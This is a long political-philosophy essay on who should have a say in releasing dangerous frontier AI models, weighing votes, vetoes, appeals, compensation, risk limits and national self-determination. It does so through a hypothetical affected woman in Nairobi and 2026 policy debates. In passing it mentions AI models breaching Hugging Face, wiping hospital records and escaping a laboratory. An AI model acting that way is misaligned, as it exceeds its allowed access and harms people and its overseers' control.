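A right to contest a decision requires someone else to judge the dispute. Pettit suggests that when debate doesn't settle a question, people may still agree on a fair way to settle it, such as a vote among representatives or a ruling by an impartial umpire. Goodin looked for workable substitutes for a worldwide vote. His second-best arrangement, as Koenig-Archibugi explains, would keep existing states but add a limited "world government" to hear appeals from people affected by states in which they have no vote. If the United States let a company release a dangerous model, the woman in Nairobi could ask this body to intervene.

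A right to appeal a company's decision to release a model might be worth more to an affected person than one ballot among billions, because a good argument can win an appeal however few people make it. It would also answer much of the complaint about domination, since the company could no longer act with impunity. But an appeal takes time, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied its files. The appeal would protect her only if the release had to wait for the ruling, and then weak complaints could delay useful models for months.

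The umpire also needs a standard to apply. Judges can decide whether a company exceeded a set limit on risk. Without such a limit, they would have to decide for everyone how much risk is acceptable, which is the power she objected to the company having.

### From a vote to a veto

A vote lets people decide for themselves, and it need not be by simple majority. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) thinks supermajorities are better for big decisions, such as amending a constitution, and for protecting permanent minorities. He also sees a use for rules that let a minority act, such as by forcing legislators to record their votes so that the public can hold them to account. A worldwide body could, for example, require two-thirds of its members to approve the release of an AI model, and let any tenth of them force the company to publish its test results. But a woman in Nairobi could still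 vote against the release, lose, and have to live with the danger.

Nozick used the marriage example, which Valentini adapted, to argue that being affected by a decision doesn't entitle someone even to a vote on it, since a woman's suitors have no vote on whom she marries. Fung answers that the example works only against a loose version of the all-affected principle. On his version, a person should have influence over an organization, such as a government or a company, if its decisions regularly or deeply affect her important interests. This version applies to AI companies but not to marriages.

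The reply isn't quite enough, because organizations also make choices like the bride's. A hospital that drops its only supplier may ruin it, yet the supplier gets no vote on the contract. Fung can say that influence needn't mean a vote, and that the supplier had some influence because it could offer a better price. That seems right, but then we can't work out from the principle alone which entitlement the woman in Nairobi should have.

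Nozick's example can also support a veto, which is a much stronger entitlement than a vote. Each suitor has a veto over his own marriage, since the woman can't marry him unless he agrees. When a decision concerns someone's own life or body, we often require that person's consent and wouldn't accept a majority vote instead. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would save her life and everyone else in the hospital thinks she should have it. If we need a person's consent to a risk meant to benefit her, it is hard to see why we wouldn't need it for a risk that mostly benefits other people.

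*Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) argues that the ability to make voluntary agreements can sometimes satisfy the principle, because people can use them to advance their own interests. An AI company's customers and investors can protect themselves by turning down its terms. The woman in Nairobi gets no offer to turn down, and the company couldn't easily make her one, since it can't release the model and spare only her the danger.

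### Eight billion vetoes

If each of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive could veto the release, a single refusal would be enough to stop the company. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, we should expect about 8,200 refusals. If that chance were one in ten billion, and people decided independently, somebody would still refuse about 56% of the time. Real people would refuse far more often than that, because some would misunderstand the question or dislike the company, and others would hold out for payment.

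Giving the veto to governments could still leave most proposals blocked. The United Nations has 193 member states. If each had an independent 1% chance of refusing a proposal, at least one would refuse about 86% of the time.

A veto protects whatever happens by default, and the default can be dangerous too, so even someone who wants to stop the release may have reason to oppose giving everyone a veto. Suppose companies are free to release what they like, and a treaty would restrain them. If everyone has a veto over the treaty, a single investor can block it. Or suppose criminals have stolen a powerful model, and a company could release a newer one that would help defend hospitals and power grids, at some small risk of its own. If one person vetoed the release, everyone would remain exposed to the criminals.

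A defender of the veto could restrict it to acts that impose a new risk. The investor then couldn't veto the treaty, because restraining dangerous releases doesn't endanger him. The restriction wouldn't help with the stolen model, since people are in danger there whether or not the company acts. Even the restricted veto would be hard to justify to a man with an incurable disease, who might lose his chance of a treatment because one stranger objected.

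### Risks that people run for one another

If a company can't get everyone's consent, it needs some other justification for endangering people who would refuse. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that one person may expose another to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. In road traffic, for example, drivers endanger one another, but they all gain from living in a place with ambulances and deliveries. Someone who never agreed to this arrangement can still see that she is better off in a town that allows traffic under fair rules.

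Frontier AI does badly by this standard. The risk-taking is hardly mutual, because the woman in Nairobi doesn't impose any comparable risk on people in San Francisco. She may not benefit overall either. In the earlier worked example, each outsider lost a net 0.3 years of life from a release. If its benefits to her were worth half a year instead of a tenth of a year, she would gain slightly overall. But residents of the company's home country would still have a net gain six times as large for the same danger, which she could reasonably call unfair.

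The condition suggests steps a company could take without asking eight billion people for permission, such as supplying the medicines cheaply in poor countries or sharing its revenue with them. But someone has to judge whether the scheme is fair and whether it works to the advantage of the woman in Nairobi. If the company makes that judgment, she again has her interests considered but no say in the decision.

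### A veto held by a people

A group can also hold a veto together, so that one dissenter can't block everything. The best-known example is free, prior and informed consent, a standard for projects that are on indigenous peoples' lands or use their resources. Under this standard, the people concerned should be able to decide without pressure, before the project goes ahead, and knowing what it involves. The standard appears in the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2007 by 143 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The declaration isn't legally binding, but Canada passed an act in 2021 to bring its law into line with it, and British Columbia made a similar commitment in 2019.

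People disagree about whether the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples grants a veto. Under Article 32, states must consult indigenous peoples in good faith "in order to obtain" their consent before approving a project that affects their land. Some governments read this as a duty to seek consent, so that a state that has consulted honestly and failed to reach agreement may still approve the project. On the other reading, the state must obtain consent, because the requirement means little if the government can proceed without it. The declaration is stricter about hazardous materials: states must ensure that nobody stores them on indigenous land without the people's consent. This provision is the declaration's closest parallel to frontier AI, and it looks like a veto.

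In British Columbia, the Gitxaała Nation and the Ehattesaht First Nation challenged a system that let people register mineral claims without first consulting the affected nations. In December 2025 the province's Court of Appeal held, by two judges to one, that the system was inconsistent with Article 32. But their complaint was about the lack of consultation, so the ruling didn't establish that a nation could refuse after being consulted.

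In Panama, a refusal had a more immediate effect. In February 2013 the body representing the country's seven indigenous peoples withdrew from a United Nations programme to reduce emissions from deforestation, complaining that it had failed to guarantee respect for their rights and their full participation. The programme halted the next month, pending an independent investigation. The peoples had leverage, probably because a forest programme is hard to run without the people who live in the forests. An AI company needs nothing from most of the people it endangers, so they couldn't stop it by withdrawing.

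A community that can veto a project can also bargain over its terms. Canadian developers and Indigenous communities often sign impact benefit agreements, contracts that set out what money, jobs and environmental protection a community will get from a project. This can be a good use of a veto, but the contracts are confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a community got a fair deal.

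If Kenya held a collective veto over dangerous models, it would decide whether to use it through its own procedures, and a handful of dissenters couldn't decide alone. Individual Kenyans would have whatever influence those procedures gave them. A mine mainly affects the people who live around it, so few peoples could claim a veto over it, but a risk of extinction gives every people in the world the same claim. If they all held vetoes, a single government could block a model for everyone.

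### Compensation and limits on power

Goodin's third-best arrangement gives outsiders no part in the decision. As Koenig-Archibugi describes it, international law would oblige states to compensate people who were affected by a decision but had no chance to take part in it. This could deal with many of the harms AI might cause. When OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, the company could be expected to know how much it had lost. A state could likewise compensate a foreign hospital whose records a model had wiped, or a family whose relative died because a model recommended the wrong dose. For such victims, prompt compensation may be worth more than a vote would have been.

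Compensation is less workable for larger disasters. If an engineered disease killed a hundred million people, compensation at a hypothetical $1 million per death would total $100 trillion, more than any company could pay. The threat of liability would also stop working as a deterrent well before this point, because a company that can lose only what it owns would lose the same amount whether ten million people died or a hundred million.

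Since nobody could pay or be paid after extinction, the company would have to pay in advance. At the same rate, it would owe each person $100 for a one in ten thousand chance of death, or $820 billion in total. But a woman who would never have accepted the risk for $100 would still have to run it, and the money would be of no use to her if the worst happened. If the rate depended on local incomes, the company would also pay Kenyans less than Americans for the same risk.

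Limits on power can protect people before any harm occurs. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin says the right way to form a demos is to extend "the vote, or equivalent protections" to all affected interests. He is thinking mainly of future generations, who can't vote, and he concludes that democracy itself requires limits on what present majorities may do to them. Similarly, he thinks that whatever reason we have for counting votes is also a reason not to let a vote authorize genocide. *Defining the demos* relies mainly on such limits. On its account, any group of people, however it formed, may regulate its own affairs but may not harm outsiders. The United States would then have to stop its companies from endangering the woman in Nairobi, but it wouldn't have to give her a vote on AI.

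When the danger is extinction, a ban on imposing costs on outsiders is a much better substitute for a vote than compensation is. But a strict ban would also close coal plants and stop a good deal of shipping, so somebody has to decide how much risk is too much. People abroad could reasonably want a say in that decision.

Koenig-Archibugi suggests giving more people a say in "upstream" decisions, which restrict what later decision-makers can choose. As the options narrow, they usually affect fewer people, so fewer people need a say downstream. For example, the world's people might have a say in a rule that nobody may release a model with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. Companies and national regulators could then choose among the permitted models without consulting people worldwide about each one. A risk right at that limit would still mean an expected toll of 8,200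 deaths, so it matters where the limit is set and who estimates whether a model meets it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable. More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered the statement. According to the Future of Life Institute, the signatories include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

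The demand for buy-in comes closest to a collective veto, because companies would have to wait until the public agreed, even if they had consulted it carefully. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* criticizes companies for going ahead without "broad public consent". But buy-in may be a weaker condition than consent. A company could win buy-in with a good advertising campaign, which wouldn't be enough for a doctor to get a patient's informed consent.

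The signatories don't specify which public has to agree. Nolan (2025) reports in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* that the institute published a poll with the statement, and that the public generally agreed with it. According to a comment under the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), only 5% of respondents supported fast, unregulated development, and 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until certain conditions had been proven. The respondents were American adults, so if a similar poll could one day show buy-in, the woman in Nairobi would have no part in it. One signatory explains in *The perpetual technological cage* that they signed because they think that without a global consensus everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. That reading would include her, but the statement's wording doesn't require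 it.

It is also unclear how much agreement would count as strong. If 80% of the world's people were in favour, more than 1.6 billion would not be. Nor is it clear whether a poll would be enough or a referendum or legislative vote would be needed, or whether the public could change its mind after the work had started. The loose wording probably made it easier for people with politics as different as Steve Bannon's and Susan Rice's to sign, and a two-line statement can't be expected to include detailed voting rules. But without such rules, a government that wanted to lift the ban could decide which public to consult, what to ask and when.

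## National self-determination as a defence against outsiders' claims

Suppose that only the American public's agreement counts, and that after a long debate Americans choose to let their companies build superintelligence under careful rules written by Congress. Many people would say this settles the matter, because a people has a right to govern itself without asking the rest of the world for permission. This right, national self-determination, is probably the best reason to think the woman in Nairobi has no claim to a vote on American AI policy, however much it affects her.

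### A shared political will

*Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (Stilz 2024) gives the fullest version of the defence. Stilz agrees with many supporters of the all-affected principle that people should direct their own lives, and that other people's political decisions can threaten this. But she doubts that a vote removes the threat. For example, if friends at a restaurant decide by majority vote what each of them will eat, none of them becomes freer by having a vote on her own dinner.

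In Stilz's view, a shared political will makes people self-governing. Citizens share a political will if they want to run their institutions together and broadly agree on how to do it, even if they argue about taxes or schools. Stilz, for example, often disagrees with her colleagues about whom their department should hire, but she would still rather they decided together, by procedures they all accept. She would feel disrespected if the dean overruled them, even to appoint the candidate she wanted. Citizens don't need a common language or culture, and they often come to value governing together only after years of working together under the same institutions.

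Stilz tests the idea on an imaginary case. In 1945 the United States annexes the part of Germany it occupies, after a referendum in which Germans and Americans have equal votes and the Americans outvote the Germans. Both peoples have voted, yet the annexation is plainly illegitimate, because it forces Germans into a state they don't want to share.

A worldwide vote on American AI policy would put Americans in something like the Germans' position. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so everyone else could impose rules that American courts and police would then have to enforce. But Americans would lose less self-government than the Germans would have, and the narrower the vote, the less they would lose. Annexation would have given Americans power over every part of German public life, whereas a worldwide vote on dangerous models would leave Americans in charge of their own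 schools, taxes and courts.

### Equality and solidarity

Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, also argues that democracy belongs within the state, but she bases her argument on what democracy needs. She regards political equality as part of what democracy is, and solidarity as something that helps it work. In her view, states secure their citizens' equality, foster solidarity among them, and make it clear which representatives answer to whom. She argues that a demos defined by who is affected or coerced would be too large and unstable to do these things. She also rejects a worldwide demos under a world state.

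Miller (2020) explains in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* why stability matters for equality. When a group makes a single decision, the majority usually gets its way and the minority gets nothing. Over a long series of decisions, each member can expect to be on the winning side more often than not, as long as the same majority doesn't win every time. Solidarity also helps, because people who care about one another are reluctant to adopt policies that some of them would find intolerable.

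This is a serious objection to giving every decision its own electorate of affected people, since nobody would vote with the same people for long. It is a weaker objection to a worldwide electorate for extinction risk, which would consist of the same people each time. But a body that dealt only with AI might split the same way on every vote, with the few countries that have leading AI companies on one side and everyone else on the other. Americans would then be a permanent minority, which Miller wants boundaries to prevent.

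Rodin (2025), in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, draws on Bernard Williams to argue that a democratic state has to be legitimate only in relation to its own citizens. He thinks Abizadeh's approach would leave the state's legitimacy permanently open to question. He may be right about a government's authority to tax and imprison the people it governs. But the woman in Nairobi is objecting that the US government lets a company endanger her, not disputing its authority over Americans. A government that is legitimate at home can still wrong people abroad, for example by starting an unjust war.

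### Which decisions belong to a people?

Miller thinks theorists have concentrated on who should take part in a decision (its constituency) and neglected two other variables. These are the decision's domain (the territory and people it applies to) and the scope of the democratic body making it (the range of issues that body may decide). Oxford City Council can decide about rubbish collection but not health services, and this isn't obviously undemocratic. Ideally, the people who live in an area, and nobody else, decide the issues that are properly theirs. When constituency, domain and scope don't match, we can change any of the three.

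If Congress decides whether a company may release a dangerous model, the constituency and the legal domain are both American, but the danger is worldwide. One option is to change the constituency by giving foreigners a vote. A second is to shrink the domain, but that wouldn't help, because although Congress can restrict a medical model to American hospitals, it can't keep a catastrophe within American borders. The third is to change the scope, so that a higher level of authority decides how much worldwide risk is acceptable and Congress decides everything else.

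Miller allows for changes like this, since he thinks decisions in a particular field may belong at a higher or lower level than the one that now makes them. But he doesn't think the higher level has to be democratic. States can make legitimate rules by negotiating with one another, and he suspects that proposals to democratize the United Nations would look less attractive once people examined how they would work.

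The defence still covers most AI policy. Americans can decide for themselves whether their schools use AI tutors and how copyright law treats the text that companies train on, even though both choices affect people abroad. Stilz gives the parallel case of the Navajo Nation choosing whether its elementary schools teach in English or Navajo. The choice matters to outsiders who sell textbooks or teach English, but she thinks it belongs to the Navajo alone.

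It is less clear that the defence covers a company. Stilz thinks that organizations have some right to run their own affairs. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, more people than it had students and faculty, and it didn't owe them a part in its admissions decisions. But when a company decides on its own to train a model, the American people have at most decided to leave the choice to the company. On Stilz's account, even if that policy were unpopular, it could count as self-government as long as Americans accept the institutions that produced it. They still couldn't give a company more freedom to endanger foreigners than they had themselves.

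### What a people may not do to outsiders

Stilz writes that a people may not use that freedom to make decisions that "significantly harm others or threaten their essential rights". Just as Harvard can choose its students but can't turn applicants away because of their race, a people can run its own affairs only within the bounds of justice to others. Other countries may require it to join global institutions where its cooperation is essential, as with climate change and refugees.

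She doesn't say how likely a harm must be before it counts. But it would be strange to deny that a one in ten thousand chance of killing everyone threatens people's essential rights. So the best-developed defence of self-determination probably doesn't protect the decision that worries the woman in Nairobi.

Stilz argues that the remedy does not have to be a vote. In one of her examples, factories in Peru pollute the air over Bolivia, and the two countries vote together on emissions. If nearly all of the 30 million Peruvians put factory jobs first, the 10 million Bolivians will be outvoted. An international commission that heard the Bolivians' case and let them appeal might protect them better without giving them a vote.

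Americans couldn't outvote the rest of the world on frontier AI as the Peruvians outvote the Bolivians, because 96 per cent of the world's people live outside the United States. Stilz's other worry, that voters would know and care too little about distant people's lives, still applies. For instance, a worldwide majority with few AI companies of its own might block a fairly safe model without much thought for the Americans who would lose their jobs.

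She suggests international courts or oversight bodies instead, perhaps with proportionate representation for non-Western states. She doesn't claim to have ruled out global democracy altogether. She leaves aside the argument that people need equal votes to be recognized as equals, and accepts that this argument might extend beyond the state.

### Other peoples govern themselves too

Kenyans also have institutions that they run together, which a catastrophe could destroy. An engineered disease that killed a tenth of the population and brought down the government would damage Kenya's self-government far more than a few foreign votes would damage America's. Extinction would end Kenya's self-government permanently. The symmetry argument is therefore that if self-determination is important enough to keep Kenyans out of American decisions, it should also be important enough to protect Kenya from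 dangers that Americans create.

International law supports the starting point of this defence. Criddle (2024) points out in *Extraterritoriality's Empire* that two major human rights treaties give the right of self-determination to "all peoples", and that a 1970 UN declaration obliges every state to respect it. The right includes freedom from uninvited foreign rule. Criddle argues that a state violates this freedom when it applies its laws to foreigners abroad who haven't accepted them, even if it means well and never enforces them. One of his examples is European Union law that constrains how Silicon Valley companies use AI.

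On this account, the right gives Kenyans less protection from American companies than it gives those companies from Kenyan law. If Kenya made it a crime for anyone in the world to release a highly dangerous model, Criddle would presumably call this foreign rule over Californians. A company that released such a model wouldn't be imposing any law on Kenya, so it wouldn't violate the right in the same way. Criddle thinks states have other powerful ways to deal with threats from abroad. But he also says the right is meant to secure freedom from domination, in the republican sense. If Maheshwari and Nyholm are right that imposing a risk can dominate people, a dangerous release conflicts with the right's purpose even though it imposes no foreign law.

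A defender of national control can accept all this and reply that it gives Kenya a right not to be endangered, not a right to vote. My duty not to burn down my neighbour's house lets him stop me from lighting a fire against his wall, but it doesn't give him a vote on what I cook. Kenya's right not to be invaded likewise doesn't entitle it to seats in foreign parliaments. This seems right as an argument against giving Kenyans votes in American elections. If each people voted in the other's elections, neither would have the self-government that the symmetry argument was meant to protect.

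But someone has to decide how much danger is too much. If Congress sets the limit alone, Americans decide how large a chance of destruction Kenya must live with, which is surely a decision about Kenya, but if Kenya sets it alone, Kenyans are governing companies in California. The two peoples would have to agree on a limit. Criddle's account allows for this, because a people that has accepted a rule in a treaty isn't under foreign rule when another state applies it.

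So the symmetry argument supports something between a bare duty and an individual vote. Each people has a claim, as a people, to take part in setting the limit. This is better understood as a claim to a fair part in the negotiations than as a veto, because if every government had a veto, any one of them could block any limit.

### How governments use the argument

The American government made its own version of this defence repeatedly in 2026. In New Delhi in February, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). He told other countries that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology for the benefit of their people, and offered them American technology for this purpose.

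In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control". MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that Kratsios told the Security Council the next day that Americans' representatives would regulate AI on their behalf, and that other countries should "do the same" for their people. Trump was still rejecting "globalist regulation" when he spoke to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).

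Kratsios's advice works well for the use of AI inside a country. Kenya can regulate AI in its own hospitals, and may well want different rules from America's. But no Kenyan law can keep a model from escaping a laboratory in California. Buying American technology doesn't give a country much control over it either. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June to suspend access to its two most advanced models, any foreign hospital that relied on them would have lost them.

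American representatives have also left much to the companies. The White House accord six of them signed in September is voluntary, and Journal du Net's *Donald Trump rejette toute réglementation mondialiste de l'IA* (2026) describes the government as preferring self-regulation and predicts no federal AI law or regulation during Trump's term. If that is right, the appeal to American self-government mainly protects company leaders' decisions, though the government can still step in, as it did in June.

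Several smaller countries want more international control, partly because they have so little control of their own. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister and Finland's president, backed by more than 20 other leaders, called in September for mandatory independent safety tests before companies deploy new models. They also asked UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and call states together when models reached certain capability levels. Singapore's foreign minister suggested exploring a UN convention on AI safeguards, modelled on the approach to climate change.

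The proposed institution looks much more like the oversight bodies that Stilz prefers to global democracy, and it would not give foreigners a vote in American politics. To reject it on grounds of self-determination, the American government would need a right to decide alone even about serious dangers to other peoples, which is a stronger right than the one Stilz defends.

China didn't join the Norwegian and Finnish initiative, but it supports a global framework under the UN, which its ambassador said should rest on consensus. Depending on how the UN defined consensus, this might let China refuse any rule it disliked. The ambassador also said every country should be free to choose its AI technology according to its own needs. He was criticizing Pax Silica, an American effort to make Western supply chains for AI and computer chips less dependent on China.

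In India, the American appeal to sovereignty was largely about access to AI technology. Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reports that Kratsios told his audience Trump had repealed export rules from the previous administration that put India in a "second tier". At the same summit, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that a handful of countries and a few billionaires shouldn't decide AI's future. India could have all the AI technology it wanted and still have no influence over the risks American companies take.

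### The race with China

Trump also argues that restraint could cost the United States its lead. In September he and Xi Jinping agreed on a hotline for high-risk AI incidents, but he ruled out closer cooperation because America was "leading by a lot". "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to The Irish Times.

This isn't really an argument about self-determination, and it can be used against self-government inside the United States. In November 2025 Trump complained that state AI laws were holding the industry back and warned that China could catch up unless one federal standard replaced them, as International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Thinks China Can Beat US in the AI Race* (2025) reports. Californians who want stricter rules than the federal government does are also a self-governing community, at least on some matters.

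The race could still give people in Kenya a reason to oppose American restraint. Suppose, with invented figures, that American and Chinese companies each impose a 1% chance of catastrophe on the world, or about 2% together. If the Americans stop and the Chinese carry on, the risk falls to 1%. The Americans lose their lead, but the woman in Nairobi is safer. If the Chinese companies instead respond by taking fewer precautions and their risk rises to 3%, American restraint has made her worse off. The argument depends on how China would behave, which Trump's remark about leading by a lot doesn't address.

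If both countries stopped, the risk in this example would disappear, so fear of losing the race is a reason to seek an agreement that binds both sides. The best objection, and a serious one, is that China might sign and then cheat, which is why the Norwegian and Finnish proposal includes verification. But this objection applies more to a badly designed agreement than to international control itself, and American officials have been rejecting both.

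## Whether a global constituency could decide democratically

Suppose the American and Chinese governments agreed to let the world's people decide how large a risk of extinction AI companies may impose on them. Many political scientists think the world's people still couldn't decide this democratically. Their slogan, "No global demos, no global democracy", began as a complaint about the European Union. Critics said the Union couldn't be properly democratic because there was no European people, bound together by sympathy and willing to tackle shared problems. If Europe has this difficulty, it is presumably greater for the world as a whole.

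In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, Valentini (2014) finds four claims behind the slogan in the title: that a global democracy would be undesirable because no decision concerns everyone in the world, that it couldn't work today, that it could never work, and that people could reach it only by doing terrible moral harm. She accepts only the second. She doesn't think it is a reason to give up, because abolition was worth pursuing when slavery was widespread, even though nobody could have shown in detail how to achieve it or what would replace slavery.

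Decisions that risk human extinction concern everyone, contrary to the claim that no decision does. Thomas Christiano's requirement that people have roughly equal stakes is also easier to meet for these decisions than for trade. The claim about moral cost depends on the assumption that a people forms by struggling against a tyrant, so a world people would first need a world tyrant. Valentini replies that communities have also united out of fear of the violence they could do to one another. The remaining question is whether a worldwide vote could work, now or ever.

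### What a group needs in order to decide

A group can be entitled to make a decision and still be unable to make it. *Can there be a global demos?* (List and Koenig-Archibugi 2010) counts people as a demos only if, given democratic institutions, they could act together as a well-run state does. A demos needs coherent majority opinions and enough unity among its members to accept decisions and carry them out. List and Koenig-Archibugi think that Iraqis were at first too divided to govern themselves together after the American invasion in 2003, however desirable that was.

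Majority opinion can be incoherent even when every voter is sensible. Suppose a worldwide vote offers a ban on superintelligence, a system of international licences, or no restrictions. A third of voters fear the technology, so they prefer a ban to licences and licences to no restrictions. Another third want new medicines soon but with some supervision, so they like licences best and a ban least. The remaining third want no restrictions, but prefer a ban to licences because they expect licences to hand the technology to a few rich companies. Two-thirds then prefer a ban to licences, two-thirds prefer licences to no restrictions, and two-thirds prefer no restrictions to a ban. Whichever policy wins, two-thirds of voters prefer one of the alternatives.

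If every possible ranking of the options were equally common, such cycles would become more likely as voters and options multiplied, so an electorate of billions would seem especially prone to them. List and Koenig-Archibugi reply that real opinions aren't spread so evenly, and even a slight unevenness can make cycles much rarer. Studies of real electorates have found few cycles, though List and Koenig-Archibugi know of none that examined opinion across borders.

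A narrower question would also help. If people vote only on the highest permitted chance of extinction, most of them probably have a favourite limit and like other limits less the further they are from it. Such preferences, called single-peaked, rule out cycles. Suppose 30% of voters favour a limit of zero, 25% one in a million, 25% one in ten thousand, and 20% one in a hundred. A limit of one in a million beats zero by 70 to 30 and either looser limit by at least 55 to 45.

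This works only if voters roughly agree that the limit is a question about danger, even if they disagree about where to set it. Someone who thinks a moderate limit would only protect the companies already in the lead might prefer either extreme to anything in between, and enough such voters could bring the cycles back.

### One vote among billions

Robert Dahl argued in 1999 that international organizations can't be democratic. *Is global democracy possible?* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2011) quotes his claim that an ordinary citizen's opportunities to participate effectively in a world government's decisions would "diminish to the vanishing point".

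But Dahl had also written, with Edward Tufte in 1973, that a reasonable democrat might accept less influence over a government that could achieve more. A Kenyan's share in a national decision is about 150 times as large as her share in a global one. Kenya's government, however, has almost no control over a laboratory in California, so a tiny share in a body that could stop the laboratory from releasing a model might be worth more to her.

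The exchange is less attractive for an American. Her share in decisions about American companies would fall to about a twenty-fourth of what it is now, although she would gain a share in decisions about Chinese companies, where she now has none. Restricting the body to extinction risk would limit how much national influence people had to give up, but it wouldn't make anyone's vote count for more.

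### Solidarity and shared debate

Critics such as Miller and Song think the world's peoples lack the trust and common principles on which national democracies rely. The political scientist Robert Keohane adds that these peoples don't share a sense of common destiny or regularly discuss public policy with one another. Without such discussion, a Kenyan and an American might vote on the same AI rule after hearing different accounts of what it would do.

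Koenig-Archibugi tests objections like these by asking whether democracy strictly requires the conditions that critics say are missing. He treats something that has never happened as possible unless it would lack a condition that research supports as necessary. He therefore looks for countries that became democracies without the supposed condition, because one clear case shows that it isn't necessary, even if it makes democracy easier.

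He finds such cases for almost every condition. A study of 166 countries by Steven Fish and Robin Brooks found that ethnic, linguistic and religious divisions had no significant effect on democracy after controlling for income and other factors. Other research found that countries had become democracies at almost any level of income, although rich democracies lasted longer. Around the turn of the century, Brazil and South Africa were nearly as unequal as the world as a whole. Andrew Rose's study of over 200 countries even found that larger ones scored better on several measures of democracy.

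By 2009, India had been a democracy for decades despite lacking most of the supposed conditions for democracy. It had nearly 1.2 billion people when it held its election that year. The 1991 census had recorded 22 languages with more than a million speakers each, and in 2004 nearly 40% of adults couldn't read.

This is good evidence against the claim that a worldwide democracy is impossible. It shows much less about how likely one is, as Koenig-Archibugi accepts. The comparison is also with countries, most of which already have some kind of working government when they become democracies. India's founders inherited an administration, courts and an army from British rule, whereas a global electorate would inherit nothing similar.

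Valentini thinks a democracy needs some trust but not much solidarity. Citizens of large countries feel little for most of their compatriots, and a jobless Spaniard may feel closer to a jobless American than to a rich Spanish banker. But she thinks the necessary trust doesn't exist at the global level, and that a global body with a single task would face the same problem. In her example, a democratic climate organization holds polluters responsible by ordering the United States to take in millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives, and the United States would almost certainly refuse.

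Her example is especially hard because Americans would bear a heavy burden mainly for other people's benefit. Under a limit on extinction risk, they would lose money and perhaps military advantage, but the limit would also help keep them alive, so they might accept it even if they had less goodwill towards foreigners than the refugee policy would require. They would still need to trust that Chinese companies were obeying the same limit.

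### Voters who always lose

List and Koenig-Archibugi change their example of a cycle to show why a clear majority isn't enough. Suppose the voters who prefer licences grow from a third of the world's population to just over half. The cycle disappears, because licences now beat every other option. But people are as divided as before, and the losing side may be no more willing to cooperate.

The countries with leading AI companies would have little reason to stay in a global democracy if they lost every vote. Koenig-Archibugi's definition of global democracy offers them some protection. It generally rules out vetoes for small minorities, but allows one where an impartial process finds that a vital interest is at stake. Lost profits presumably wouldn't qualify. The United States might claim that losing its military lead would, and the outcome would then depend largely on who judged the claim.

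National blocs may also be weaker than they look. Valentini notes that members of the European Parliament have for some time voted by party more than by country. In a global assembly, cautious Americans might side with cautious Kenyans against people in both countries who wanted faster AI progress.

If Americans did keep losing votes, a body that dealt only with extinction risk couldn't compensate them with concessions on trade. But they would lose much less than a minority that was outvoted on every issue.

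### People who cannot vote freely

A worldwide vote would also have to include people whose governments don't allow free elections. China alone has about a sixth of the world's population. Leaving it out would exclude those people, along with one of the two countries whose AI companies matter most. But if the Chinese government controlled how its citizens voted, it would in effect cast about a sixth of the world's votes. A government might tolerate a vote on AI more readily than one on its own leaders, but it could still control what voters heard about AI.

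The history of the United States shows that a country can long be democratic in some regions but not in others. Most accounts that Koenig-Archibugi cites treat the North and West as full democracies from the 1820s, but not the South until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Some scholars argue that Southern states were able to violate people's rights because the federal government had a weak presence there. A global body would be weaker still, so it could hardly guarantee a secret ballot in a country whose government opposed one.

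Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy: in the beginning*, thinks people find global democracy unrealistic partly because they imagine the last stage of democratization. Britain's Reform Acts, which widened the right to vote in the nineteenth century, came very late in the country's move to democracy. Earlier steps included limiting the ruler's arbitrary power and making the ruler answer to a small group, which later grew. Goodin sees similar early steps at the global level. He thinks that once rulers are accountable to someone, the circle of people they answer to "virtually never contracts".

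The American South is a large exception, because many black men there voted after the Civil War and state governments then took the vote away from them for generations. Valentini also finds it too speculative to say that global democracy is almost inevitable. But Goodin's history supports starting with something less than a worldwide vote, such as an inspectorate that answers to many governments instead of one. People in unfree countries would at first depend on governments they hadn't chosen, so for them an inspectorate would be a poor substitute for a vote.

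### Enforcing the result

If the world's people voted to forbid a release and the American government ignored them, the company could go ahead anyway. Koenig-Archibugi takes this problem seriously. He thinks central power is the one condition democracy really needs, because someone has to protect voters and get people to comply with the result. The world has much less central power than a global democracy would require.

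He denies that this power has to be a world state with a monopoly on force. The early United States had no such monopoly, and the European Union gets its members to follow its laws without one. But the EU relies on national courts and police, which mostly cooperate. A global AI body would need the same cooperation from American and Chinese authorities, whose governments would have the most to lose.

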